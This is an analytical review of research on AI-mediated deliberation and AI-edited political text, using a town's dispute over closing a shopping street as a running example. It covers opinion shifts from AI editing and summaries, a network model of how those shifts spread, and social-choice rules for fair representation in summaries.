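The researchers estimated each side's influence by converting opinions and statements into embeddings, then placing each text on a line between "Yes, I agree" and "No, I disagree". They calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's position on that line. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its weight in the mix was 0.29 for the first statements, equal to its share of the group, and rose to 0.36 for the revised statements.

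Suppose everyone in the majority is at +1 on the line and everyone in the minority is at −1. With these weights, a first statement would be at 0.42 and a revised one at 0.28, which is closer to the dissenters but still on the majority's side. The revision probably moves toward the dissenters because they had more to criticise in the first statement, and their criticisms shaped the second.

This is encouraging, but the measure is crude. A text's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly its author agreed or disagreed. The measure also doesn't account for reasons. A statement that supports the street closure "although some of us have reservations" might have the same position as one that supports it "provided disabled drivers can still reach the pharmacy", but the council could learn what the dissenters want only from the second.

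Bakker and colleagues found more direct evidence that each person's contribution matters. They sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the drafting without telling anyone. The people left out agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about as highly. A statement can read well even to someone whose view it omits, so a council can't infer from praise for the writing that everyone feels represented.

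### Why did opinions move toward the majority?

About 77% of discussions began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%, depending on the set of groups. If everyone were equally likely to switch sides, majorities would shrink more often than they grew, because more people could leave the majority than join it. In a group split four to one, for example, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it.

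The dissenters may have found the majority's reasons convincing. They may have conformed after seeing that others disagreed. Or a smoothly worded compromise may have made the majority's position sound closer to their own than it was.

A comparison group of 372 people provides some evidence against simple conformity. They read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, so they could see when they were outnumbered, yet their agreement did not rise. In the main experiments, people wrote and voted in private, and according to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Conformity alone also does not easily explain why the minority grew in at least a fifth of discussions. But people may give more weight to a text presented as the group's opinion than to four separate opinions, and they don't always notice when they are conforming.

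Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people moved toward the majority's position because they had read so many statements supporting it. Groups that saw a higher share of such statements did not move significantly further. The researchers conclude that the content of the statements caused the change. That may be right, but content includes both reasons and wording, so the test can't show whether good arguments or soothing phrases moved people.

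In one session on compulsory voting, described in the LessWrong explainer, the winning statement opposed fines for people who don't vote but proposed that the government encourage turnout in other ways, an idea no participant had suggested. Four of the five participants ended up against fines. It is hard to tell whether they saw a better way to achieve what compulsory voting was for, or whether the compromise made giving up on it feel like less of a loss. The fifth participant still disagreed at the end and had stopped contributing by the second round.

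The effect may not depend on AI, because opinions in the groups with human mediators converged to a similar extent when the human's statement won. A better test of conformity would show some people a statement labelled as their group's opinion and others the same text labelled as one stranger's essay. To test the effect of wording, researchers could vary how conciliatory a statement sounds while keeping its reasons the same. Participants reported their positions straight after the session, so researchers would need a later survey to find out whether the changes last.

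### Is an accepted statement a shared understanding?

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation should build respect, trust and empathy between opponents, which the 2024 Habermas Machine experiments did not measure. People might endorse the same words without understanding each other any better, which he calls "the illusion of consensus". He also worries that participants who regard AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

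Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants work alone, only writing opinions and judging statements, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. He adds that the designers misread Habermas, who held that people must be open to agreement to argue in good faith, but need not reach it. In his view, the machine treats any discussion that ends without agreement as a failure.

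In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives a later negotiation or vote a clearer starting point. They concede that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that people build face to face, but consider it an open question whether a good proposal needs them. They add that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints.

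This answers part of Palomo Hernández's criticism. A statement that records a disagreement honestly is useful, but the procedure rewards statements for popularity rather than candor about what divides the group. It answers Sætra less well, because participants can feel they have learned about other views without understanding them. Researchers could test this by asking each participant to explain the other side's best argument before and after the session, then having the other side judge the explanations.

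An earlier experiment suggests that AI can improve relations between opponents without changing their minds. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views in public. Neither person's position on the policy changed, so the experiment would have shown no gain on the Habermas Machine's measure of group agreement.

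### From five people to a whole town

The Habermas Machine's tests used groups of at most five people. Tessler and colleagues warn that with a thousand people, a search for popular statements could produce bland ones. Nearly everyone in a town could endorse "we all want a thriving high street", but the council would learn nothing from that about the closure.

One proposal is to divide a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten, find common ground at each, then combine the tables' statements ten at a time and repeat the process with the results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But suppose 5% of them want a six-month trial. If they are spread at random, about 60% of tables will have nobody who supports it, and most of the others will have only one or two people who do. The trial would have to make it into the statements at those tables despite having little support,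 then again at each later stage. Nobody has shown that the extra weight dissenters gained in groups of five would be enough to keep it in.

Demographic groups could also lose out through prediction errors. If the model that predicts rankings is less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, the simulated election will misrepresent their votes. People over 65 were also under-represented in the system's training data. The representative assembly produced good results overall, but Tessler and colleagues call for separate tests of particular groups. They also propose letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, which would partly meet a demand in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) that participants be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they said.

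### Mediators that join the conversation

Later experiments have mostly tested AI systems that join live group chats, without the Habermas Machine's elections. They don't replicate its results, but they show what happens when people talk to one another directly.

AI facilitators seem good at drawing out information. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), they addressed a particular group member in 68% of their messages, for example to prompt someone who had been quiet, compared with 25% for human facilitators. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which each member had some information that the others lacked. Among groups without help, 32.6% agreed on the best candidate, compared with 56.5% of groups with an AI that summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued the opposite case. In a dispute over a street closure, such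 an AI could draw out the one resident who knows why disabled drivers need to reach the pharmacy. But the hiring task had a correct answer, whereas residents may still disagree about the closure once they all have the same facts.

A larger study of decisions without a correct answer was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without them, but they did change some decisions. In the second of two experiments, one women's charity received 3.8 percentage points less when the AI summarised the discussion, and 5.5 points less when it asked questions and tried to prevent hasty agreement. The researchers had not planned this analysis. After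 reading the transcripts, they suggest that the AI gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them.

People preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But how often members spoke varied about as much with a facilitator as without one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". It suggests that participants' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a mediator protects quieter members, which is also a reason for some caution about the Habermas Machine's surveys.

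A mediator that works only with the participants' opinions also can't represent people who are absent. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, tried to solve this by having an AI speak for absent members of the public. They grouped the answers of more than 12,000 people to a Dutch climate survey into typical profiles, or personas. After every two and a half minutes of discussion, the AI chose a persona whose view was missing, introduced that persona to the group and raised its objections, with evidence from a prepared set of documents. In other sessions, an AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

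Sixteen students in four groups tried both systems, discussing offshore wind power in one session and compulsory home energy improvements in the other. Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned when they used the AI that looked for common ground, while most groups became more moderate with the personas. Students also thought the personas were better at introducing new arguments, though they reported no more respect or empathy for people who disagreed.

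Four groups are far too few to show that the personas caused the difference, and Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than conclusive. The study had no sessions without AI, and the groups' starting positions differed between the two conditions. The personas were based on real survey answers, which should make them more reliable than characters a model invents, but a model still chose which view was missing and wrote the objections. If it misjudged what absent residents think, the group would be responding to objections that nobody in the town had raised.

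## Could skewed AI text deepen political division?

A council report that exaggerates how far the centre and the outskirts disagree about closing the shopping street could turn neighbours against one another, but only if several things happen. Residents have to believe the report. It has to leave them with a worse picture of people in the other area than they already had, and that picture has to change their own views or make them resent their neighbours or the council. If the division is to affect more than feelings, policy has to change too. The evidence differs from step to step:

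| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Readers accept a slanted AI text | Experiments with people |
| AI text makes readers misjudge what others think | Experiments on AI-assisted writing |
| Small shifts in opinion add up across a community | Mathematical model and simulations |
| Exaggerated portraits make people dislike their opponents | Experiments with news stories, not AI text |
| People whose views a summary omits lose trust | No direct test |
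| Policy changes as a result | No direct test |

### Do readers accept a slanted summary?

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics. Each page had an AI summary stressing benefits, an AI summary stressing harms, or no summary. Readers' attitudes moved toward the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In an evenly split town where opinion followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise support from 50% to about 60%.

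Support for related policies moved less reliably. Summaries about harms shifted it by 0.23 standard deviations, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect. The summaries about benefits influenced attitudes more among people who trusted AI and among those who knew little about the topic.

The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much slant ordinary summaries contain. The summaries also didn't describe what other people think. Readers who doubt a health claim can look at the other search results, but most residents can't easily check a claim that 85% of the outskirts oppose the street closure. Some might still doubt it if it didn't match the views of neighbours they know.

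### What AI editing does to people's opinions

AI can also distort public opinion by rewriting individual messages. Suppose a resident writes that the closure "might be worth trying", and an AI tool turns this into "Let's give our high street back to people!" If she posts the new version, her neighbours will think she is keener on the closure than she is. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving users' posts, which it dropped in 2026.

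In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had eight open models and GPT-5.6 Luna draft posts from human-written arguments and improve real Twitter posts. The posts covered 13 contested topics in all, from abortion to school uniforms. The researchers instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of typical human texts on each side. They left out edits that switched sides, because few users would publish those, but got similar results when they included them.

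All the models shifted opinions in consistent directions, with only a few combinations of model and topic showing no clear effect. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved Twitter posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a simple lean to the left can't explain the pattern. A tendency toward upbeat wording might explain it, or the scoring programs might be mistaking upbeat wording for support. The programs sorted about 87% of the human Twitter posts correctly, but Tsirtsis and colleagues say that tests with human participants would help rule out such errors.

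The researchers also asked each model to write its own statement on every topic. The opinions in these statements had a correlation of only 0.41 with the shifts in the models' edits, and so accounted for about 17% of the variation. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their edits tended to move posts against it. A council that tested a chatbot's opinions with a questionnaire would therefore learn little about how it might reword residents' comments.

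In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, and the person could edit the AI's version. About 10,000 people read and judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them.

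On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than when they wrote alone. The distortion was greatest when the model had only a rating to work from, but it persisted when the model rewrote a full paragraph. This effect, unlike a shift toward one side, could make supporters and opponents of the street closure look further apart. But the writers also seemed friendlier and less angry, which might make disagreement easier to bear.

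Most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Warning them about the distortion did not change either behavior. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't help either. The researchers cut the exaggeration by more than half by generating several drafts and using trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's stance, but people then preferred the AI text less often. Asking residents to approve an AI version of their comments would therefore be a weak safeguard.

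### How a small shift could spread

An edited post can influence a reader, who then writes a post that AI edits in turn. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this process by adding an AI to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how people in a social network influence one another. In each round, every person's opinion becomes a weighted average:

**new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions after AI editing**

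Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that people keep on the opinion they started with. In the simplest version, the AI changes an opinion x as follows:

**edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν**

The AI's neutral point, ν, is the opinion it leaves unchanged. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the real opinion in the edited one, so a lower m means heavier editing.

Suppose everyone in a town starts at 0.5 on the street closure, the AI's neutral point is 0.7, m is 0.9 and stubbornness is 0.2. The AI edits each post from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. After reading the edited posts, everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. The AI then edits posts that express 0.516, so opinion moves to about 0.528 in the next round and about 0.536 in the one after that.

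Opinion stops moving when another round leaves it unchanged:

**x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07)**

This gives 0.28x = 0.156, so x is about 0.557. The total shift is 0.057, nearly three times the effect of one edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and the influences in the network balance, so that people exert as much influence as they receive, the general formula is:

**final shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × average shift from one edit**

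With these numbers, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or 2.86. It falls as people become more stubborn. At a stubbornness of 0.5 it is 0.91, so the town's opinion would move by less than a single edit does.

The researchers also ran simulations on real networks, including one with about 80,000 Twitter users, and based the edits on those that Gemma had actually made. When 60% of the simulated users let the model edit their posts, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the average shift from one round of edits. That was the maximum across many settings, and it requires people who are very easily swayed. In the simple formula, they would have to give their original opinion a weight of about a tenth or less.

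The study simulated changes of opinion using real networks and real edits. The simulated users took every edited post at face value, but real readers might discount posts that sound like AI, or might talk to neighbours in person. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform to test whether the multiplier exists outside the model.

### Why a shift is not a split

In the worked example, the whole town moves toward 0.7 together. An AI that edits everyone's posts this way could sway a close decision, but it doesn't by itself divide people.

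It could even narrow an existing division. Suppose half the town starts at 0.3 and half at 0.7, and each camp reads only its own members' posts. With the same values of m and λ, the model gives:

| AI editing | First camp ends at | Second camp ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| One AI for both camps, neutral point 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| A different AI for each, neutral points 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

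The gap widens only if the camps use AIs that lean in opposite directions. Even then, if everyone read posts from both camps equally, the gap would fall to 0.08 whether or not the AIs edited the posts, because all residents would see the same mixture. But if each camp used its own AI to explain posts rather than write them, the gap would be 0.14, because the camps would see different versions of the same posts.

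### Different AIs for different camps

The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts Grok to give background in short bullet points. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature using the instructions that X has published. They had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, five times each, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified the stance of every claim.

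When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of the claims agreed with it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a post opposing abortion rights than one supporting them, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

They traced most of the difference to one of the feature's four guidelines, which calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). Without that guideline, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The lean therefore came largely from X's instructions, and the company could change it by editing that guideline.

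The audit is small. It used posts from 2016 on a single issue and relied on another AI to judge the claims. Claims that support one side may also be accurate. But Gemma's edits moved posts on the same issue in the opposite direction, so two AI tools can lean opposite ways on a dispute.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that current models give more conservative answers to people who say they are conservative, so the same chatbot could tell supporters and opponents of a street closure what each wants to hear.

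It is doubtful that skewed AI text would push people in rival camps further apart. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which Americans discussed the 2024 presidential candidates with chatbots. Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points toward Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump bot, and Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris after talking to a pro-Harris bot. Bots that agreed with people had little effect, perhaps because strong supporters had little room to move. But Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which an opinionated model reinforced its users' views. Such reinforcement could plausibly deepen division, but nobody has shown that people in rival camps use AIs with opposite leanings and grow further apart as a result.

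### Exaggerated portraits of opponents

People misjudge their political opponents badly even without AI. In a survey described in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, Americans guessed that 38% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year (the actual figure is 2.2%) and that 32% of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual (the actual figure is 6%). People also overestimate how much the other party dislikes them and how willing its members are to accept political violence.

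These beliefs matter because people who think worse of their opponents tend to be more hostile to them, a pattern that *Partisan Animosity as Blame* calls a vicious circle. Correcting the beliefs has reduced hostility in several experiments, so they are probably part of the cause of hostility and not only a result of it. The effect also occurs outside American party politics. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research in which Jews and Arabs each underestimated how strongly the other group opposed violence. When researchers told Jewish and Arab citizens the truth, the citizens became more opposed to violence themselves.

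The most relevant experiment tested human journalism. Levendusky and Malhotra (2016), in *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, found that stories about a deeply divided public made readers think the public was more polarized and dislike the other party more. Yet the readers' own positions became more moderate. The Monkey Cage (2014), a political science blog, puts this change at about 5% on seven-point scales, compared with people who read about a more moderate electorate. It attributes the change to readers recoiling from the uncompromising people in the story.

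A summary that exaggerates the gap between the centre and the outskirts might therefore bring residents' opinions on the closure slightly closer together but make residents like one another less. A survey limited to opinions on the closure would not detect that harm. No comparable experiment seems to have used an AI summary, but readers would have little reason to react differently to the same description just because a model wrote it.

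The effect of how AI portrays a group also depends on what readers already believed. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) surveyed 500 Americans about environmental attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5. Republicans' answers averaged 3.73, but Democrats guessed that the average was 2.16. Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, much closer to the real average of 4.15. A model that placed Republicans at 3.0 would be skewed by 0.73 points, but a Democrat who had guessed 2.16 would have a more accurate picture after believing it. The paper found that contact with AI reduced animosity between the parties.

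A model does harm only when it exaggerates party differences more than its readers already do. Six older models exaggerated them more than survey respondents did, so this is a real risk. This may be partly because a model given only a group label can sound like an outsider imitating the group's members. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) found that giving open models long, invented life stories brought their answers much closer to those of real partisans, including partisans' mistaken beliefs about the other side.

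The evidence on news summaries is more reassuring. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of American news articles from the AI tools in three web browsers. The summaries were less slanted than the original for about 31% of ideologically slanted articles, and introduced a slant into fewer than 6% of neutral ones. They were less angry than the original for 56% of articles that expressed anger, and added anger to only 2% of the others. The researchers rated the texts mostly with another language model and didn't test whether readers felt less hostile, but the study is still good evidence that a summary can be calmer than its source. A council summary might likewise tone down an angry dispute, though it could also hide how strongly some residents feel.

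### Would people who are left out lose trust?

The browser summaries toned down 41% of the articles favourable to Republicans, but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, they toned down 35% of favourable articles and 33% of hostile ones. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from how journalists express praise and hostility in the original articles. A Republican reader who noticed it might still conclude that AI summaries were unfair.

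A skewed AI summary of a public consultation could cause resentment among the people it leaves out. Disabled drivers who told a council why they need to reach a pharmacy, for example, might find nothing about it in the summary and stop replying to consultations. They might also blame the residents whose views did appear. This is plausible, but no study appears to have shown people how an AI summarised their views and then measured their trust in the authority that commissioned the summary.

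The closest evidence is mixed. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study objected in principle to distortions of their opinions but accepted the distorted text in practice. Bakker and colleagues left some participants' opinions out of an AI-drafted statement without telling them, and those participants still rated its quality about as highly as others did. People may fail to notice that a summary has misrepresented them, which would protect trust in the council without making the summary any fairer. But none of these participants had a shop or a parking space at stake, and a resident who learns of an omission from a neighbour or a newspaper could react very differently.

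A council could test this by showing residents their own comments beside a summary that either covered or omitted them. It could then ask the residents whether they trusted the council, how they felt about the other side and whether they would take part again.

### How easily does AI text change minds?

The best evidence against the wider worry comes from an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of them a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

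AI can be very persuasive when people debate it, but people can avoid such debates. Velez and colleagues conclude that most earlier experiments, which assigned people to persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right for everyday use of chatbots. Even if conversations between neighbours multiplied the covert effect as much as in the worked example, it would be about three points.

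The finding is less reassuring about consultations. A chatbot user may seldom mention economic policy, whereas a council's summary is entirely about the dispute, reaches both sides at once and carries the council's authority. The experiment also used a chatbot that covertly argued about whether a policy was good, so it did not test what happens when a skewed summary misleads residents about what their neighbours want.

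Much of the effect of open persuasion also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points, and one with a human expert moved them by 7.3. When the researchers followed up in September 2026, the effects had fallen to 1.9 and 0.4 points. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but that would be less alarming if the advantage also disappeared within months.

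Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to AI persuasion technology, yet no evidence of it working has appeared outside experiments. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass persuasion, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of skewed text, because a shift of one or two points, spread over many users and caused by nobody in particular, would be hard to spot among everything else that changes opinion.

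Skewed AI text would also be hard to warn people about. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues on which chatbots are known to be persuasive. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence on all 60 issues by an estimated two points or more, but a label had only a small effect. The more effective warning wouldn't apply to an official summary skewed by accident, because nobody intended it to persuade.

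European law might not even require a label. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, organisations must disclose when text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest is AI-generated. But the Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility, and many council summaries would meet both conditions. The researchers also doubt that biased edits count as a "systemic risk" under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

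### Does policy follow?

No study appears to have shown that a skewed AI summary changed a policy decision. Such an effect is plausible, since Spangher and colleagues found that American agencies copy wording from public comments into new rules. But councillors also hear from colleagues, campaigners and residents, any of whom could correct a misleading summary.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Suppose 60% of residents in the outskirts oppose the street closure, but the summary gives the figure as 85%. Councillors might abandon the plan, or conclude that residents there can't be persuaded and go ahead anyway. They might also take the opposition more seriously and propose a six-month trial, so that exaggerating the division leads to a compromise. An experiment could settle some of this by giving one group of councillors an accurate summary and another a skewed one, and asking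 both to decide the same case.

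## What is a fair summary of a divided public, and how can one be produced?

A council can't get a fair summary simply by telling a model to be fair, because reasonable standards of fairness conflict. Suppose 100 residents reply to a consultation on closing the shopping street. Fifty-five support the closure, 25 oppose it because shops would lose trade, 10 want a six-month trial, and 10 are disabled drivers who need to reach the pharmacy. With 200 words to fill, the council could divide the space in at least four ways:

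| Standard | Closure (55) | Trade (25) | Trial (10) | Pharmacy (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space in proportion to numbers | 110 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| A floor of 30 words each, then the rest in proportion | 74 | 50 | 38 | 38 |
| Equal space for each distinct reason | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Extra weight for those most affected (each disabled driver counts four times) | 85 | 38 | 15 | 62 |

Proportional space shows councillors how common each view is, but 20 words may be too few to explain why a trial would help. Equal space makes room for every argument, but readers may think it means equal support. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, warn that if nine people share an opinion and one holds the opposite, a summary giving both the same space could be "highly misleading". Equal space also depends on which reasons count as separate. If cleaner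 air and quieter evenings do, supporters of the closure get 80 words instead of 50.

The argument for giving some residents' views extra weight is that they have more at stake. Sharoff argues that people with direct experience of a problem need to be able to inform decisions about it, even if experts know more about the technical side. But shopkeepers could also claim to be the most affected, and the council would have to choose between the two groups.

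The council could remove some of the conflict by printing the number of residents who hold each view beside it, much as the UK government did in its vaping consultation. Readers would no longer have to guess a view's popularity from its length, so the council could use as many words as it takes to explain each one.

### False claims and people who did not reply

Some comments will contain mistakes. If a dozen opponents write that the closure would keep ambulances out, when the plan lets them through, dropping the claim from the summary hides a fear that the council could easily put to rest, but repeating it without comment may mislead councillors. A better summary would report how many residents believe the claim and print the correction separately, under the council's name. This only works for claims that anyone can check. "Shops will lose trade" is a forecast, and officials who favour the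 closure shouldn't be able to dismiss it as an error.

Even an accurate summary of the replies leaves out people who didn't reply. Tessler and colleagues point out that groups with more time, better coordination or greater knowledge of the process can dominate public input. Using AI might also change who takes part. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea, not a working system, so experience might change their minds.

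A council can partly correct for underrepresented groups by weighting replies. If residents over 65 make up 10% of replies and 20% of the town, it can count each of their replies roughly twice. This assumes that the older residents who replied think like those who didn't, which may be wrong if the consultation was online and those who didn't reply don't use the internet.

*The Empty Chair* (2025) proposes using language models to raise missing perspectives during a discussion. It cites a Colorado experiment in which liberals moved further left and conservatives further right after discussing three political issues, so the absence of opponents can affect the people who attend. Perspectives raised by a model may therefore be useful in a meeting, but a summary shouldn't present them as residents' own comments, because models often assign opinions to the wrong groups. A short survey of randomly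 chosen residents would be better evidence of their views.

### Justified representation

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers a precise way to define the minimum representation for substantial groups. It treats the summary as a committee, possible statements as candidates, and residents' endorsements as votes. In 2017, Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced the relevant rule, justified representation, for committee elections.

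Suppose n people reply and the summary has room for k statements. Take any group of at least n/k people who all endorse the same possible statement. Justified representation requires the summary to include a statement that at least one member of the group endorses.

With 100 residents and five statements, n/k is 20. If each resident endorses only one of the four views, the 55 supporters and the 25 people worried about trade each have a claim to a statement, but the 10 who want a trial and the 10 disabled drivers do not.

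The rule has two weaknesses even for groups that are large enough. If one of 20 like-minded residents also endorses another statement in the summary, the remaining 19 have no further claim. The rule also permits lopsided summaries, because a group of 55 can claim no more than a group of 20. Fish, Gölz and colleagues therefore proposed a balanced version in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). The council must be able to assign 20 residents to each statement so that no 20 residents who share a view are all assigned to statements they don't endorse.

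| Five statements | Justified representation | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Five for the closure | Fails: the 25 worried about trade get nothing | Fails |
| One for the closure, four about trade | Passes | Fails: 35 supporters are left over |
| Three for the closure, two about trade | Passes | Passes |
| Two for the closure, one each about trade, the trial and the pharmacy | Passes | Passes |

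Both versions protect shared views, whoever holds them. Under the rule, 20 residents who want a trial have a claim even if they share nothing else, but 20 pensioners who disagree with one another have no claim as pensioners. The rule therefore suits minority views spread across a town, which a breakdown by age or district can miss.

### What about a group of ten?

The third summary in the table passes both tests but mentions neither the trial nor the pharmacy. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, point out that a very new but unpopular opinion can be left out under either version. This is troubling because the value of an objection doesn't depend on how many people make it.

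The limit is partly arithmetic, because if the town consisted of ten groups of 10, each with a different view, five statements could not include them all. A longer summary lowers the threshold, so with ten statements, a group of 10 has a claim to one. In a larger consultation where 5% of residents want a trial, the summary would need 20 statements to guarantee them one. The council's choice of length therefore determines which groups can be left out, so choosing it before reading the comments would be fairer.

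Boehmer and colleagues propose dividing up words instead of statements. Each group controls a share of the text equal to its share of the residents, so 10 people out of 100 control 20 words of a 200-word summary. That is enough for a sentence such as "Disabled drivers must still be able to reach the pharmacy by car."

A small minority could also have the right to block a summary. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes this for AI mediators that write one statement for everybody. Under its rule, the proportional veto core, 10% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same 90% of possible alternatives to it. This protects them from a statement they find terrible, but doesn't ensure that the final statement mentions the pharmacy.

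### Choosing from residents' own comments

The simplest way to apply these rules is to select actual comments. Hafid and colleagues tested several selection methods on discussions from Remesh, a platform where people write an opinion and vote on a few of the opinions written by others. A statistical model fills in the missing votes. The main results come from two controversial questions about protest, with 105 and 307 American participants.

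When the researchers picked five comments at random, more than 20% of participants endorsed none of them. Picking the most popular comments was no better, and sometimes worse, because popular comments tended to resemble one another and appeal to the same people. Methods based on justified representation did much better, especially when the summary could include only two or three comments. The researchers' own method, which combines the balanced rule with a preference for dissimilar comments, usually did best for summaries that short.

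No method did best on every measure. When more comments had to be chosen, spreading the selection across different opinions sometimes represented more people than the standard or balanced rule. Hafid and colleagues found similar patterns in data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly, where they had everyone's actual votes, so relying on estimated votes probably doesn't explain the result. A council that prints the "top five comments" could therefore needlessly leave out many residents.

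Selecting comments also preserves their wording, so the summary can't reduce a first-hand account to "accessibility concerns". But a single comment may mix several points, and most consultations don't ask residents to vote on one another's comments, so someone has to estimate which residents would endorse each comment.

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) used automatically generated endorsements to examine a summary of suggestions for improving a city. Statements about infrastructure and transport made up 21% of the input, but none appeared in the summary. Planning and the environment made up 16% of the input but half of the summary. The paper's method, which estimates how much influence each contributor had on the selection, flagged calls for better traffic flow as underrepresented. Some of the generated endorsements looked wrong, so a person would need to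 check the method's warnings.

A council that prefers a prose summary can attach quotations to it. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), argues that readers should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence. A link from each sentence to the comments behind it would help a councillor notice where the wording had softened what people wrote. To find comments the summary left out, the council would also need a list of every comment without a link. No trial appears to have tested whether the links or the list would make summaries more complete.

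### Writing new statements

Existing comments may not include one that 20 people would all endorse, even if they largely agree. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to write new statements for such groups. With 100 people and five statements, their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o drafts statements for clusters of people with similar views.
2. GPT-4o predicts how well each draft captures each person's view, on a scale from 0 to 6.
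3. A program finds each draft's 20th-highest rating and chooses the draft for which that rating is highest.
4. The program assigns the chosen draft to the 20 people predicted to rate it highest, sets them aside, and repeats the process with everyone else.

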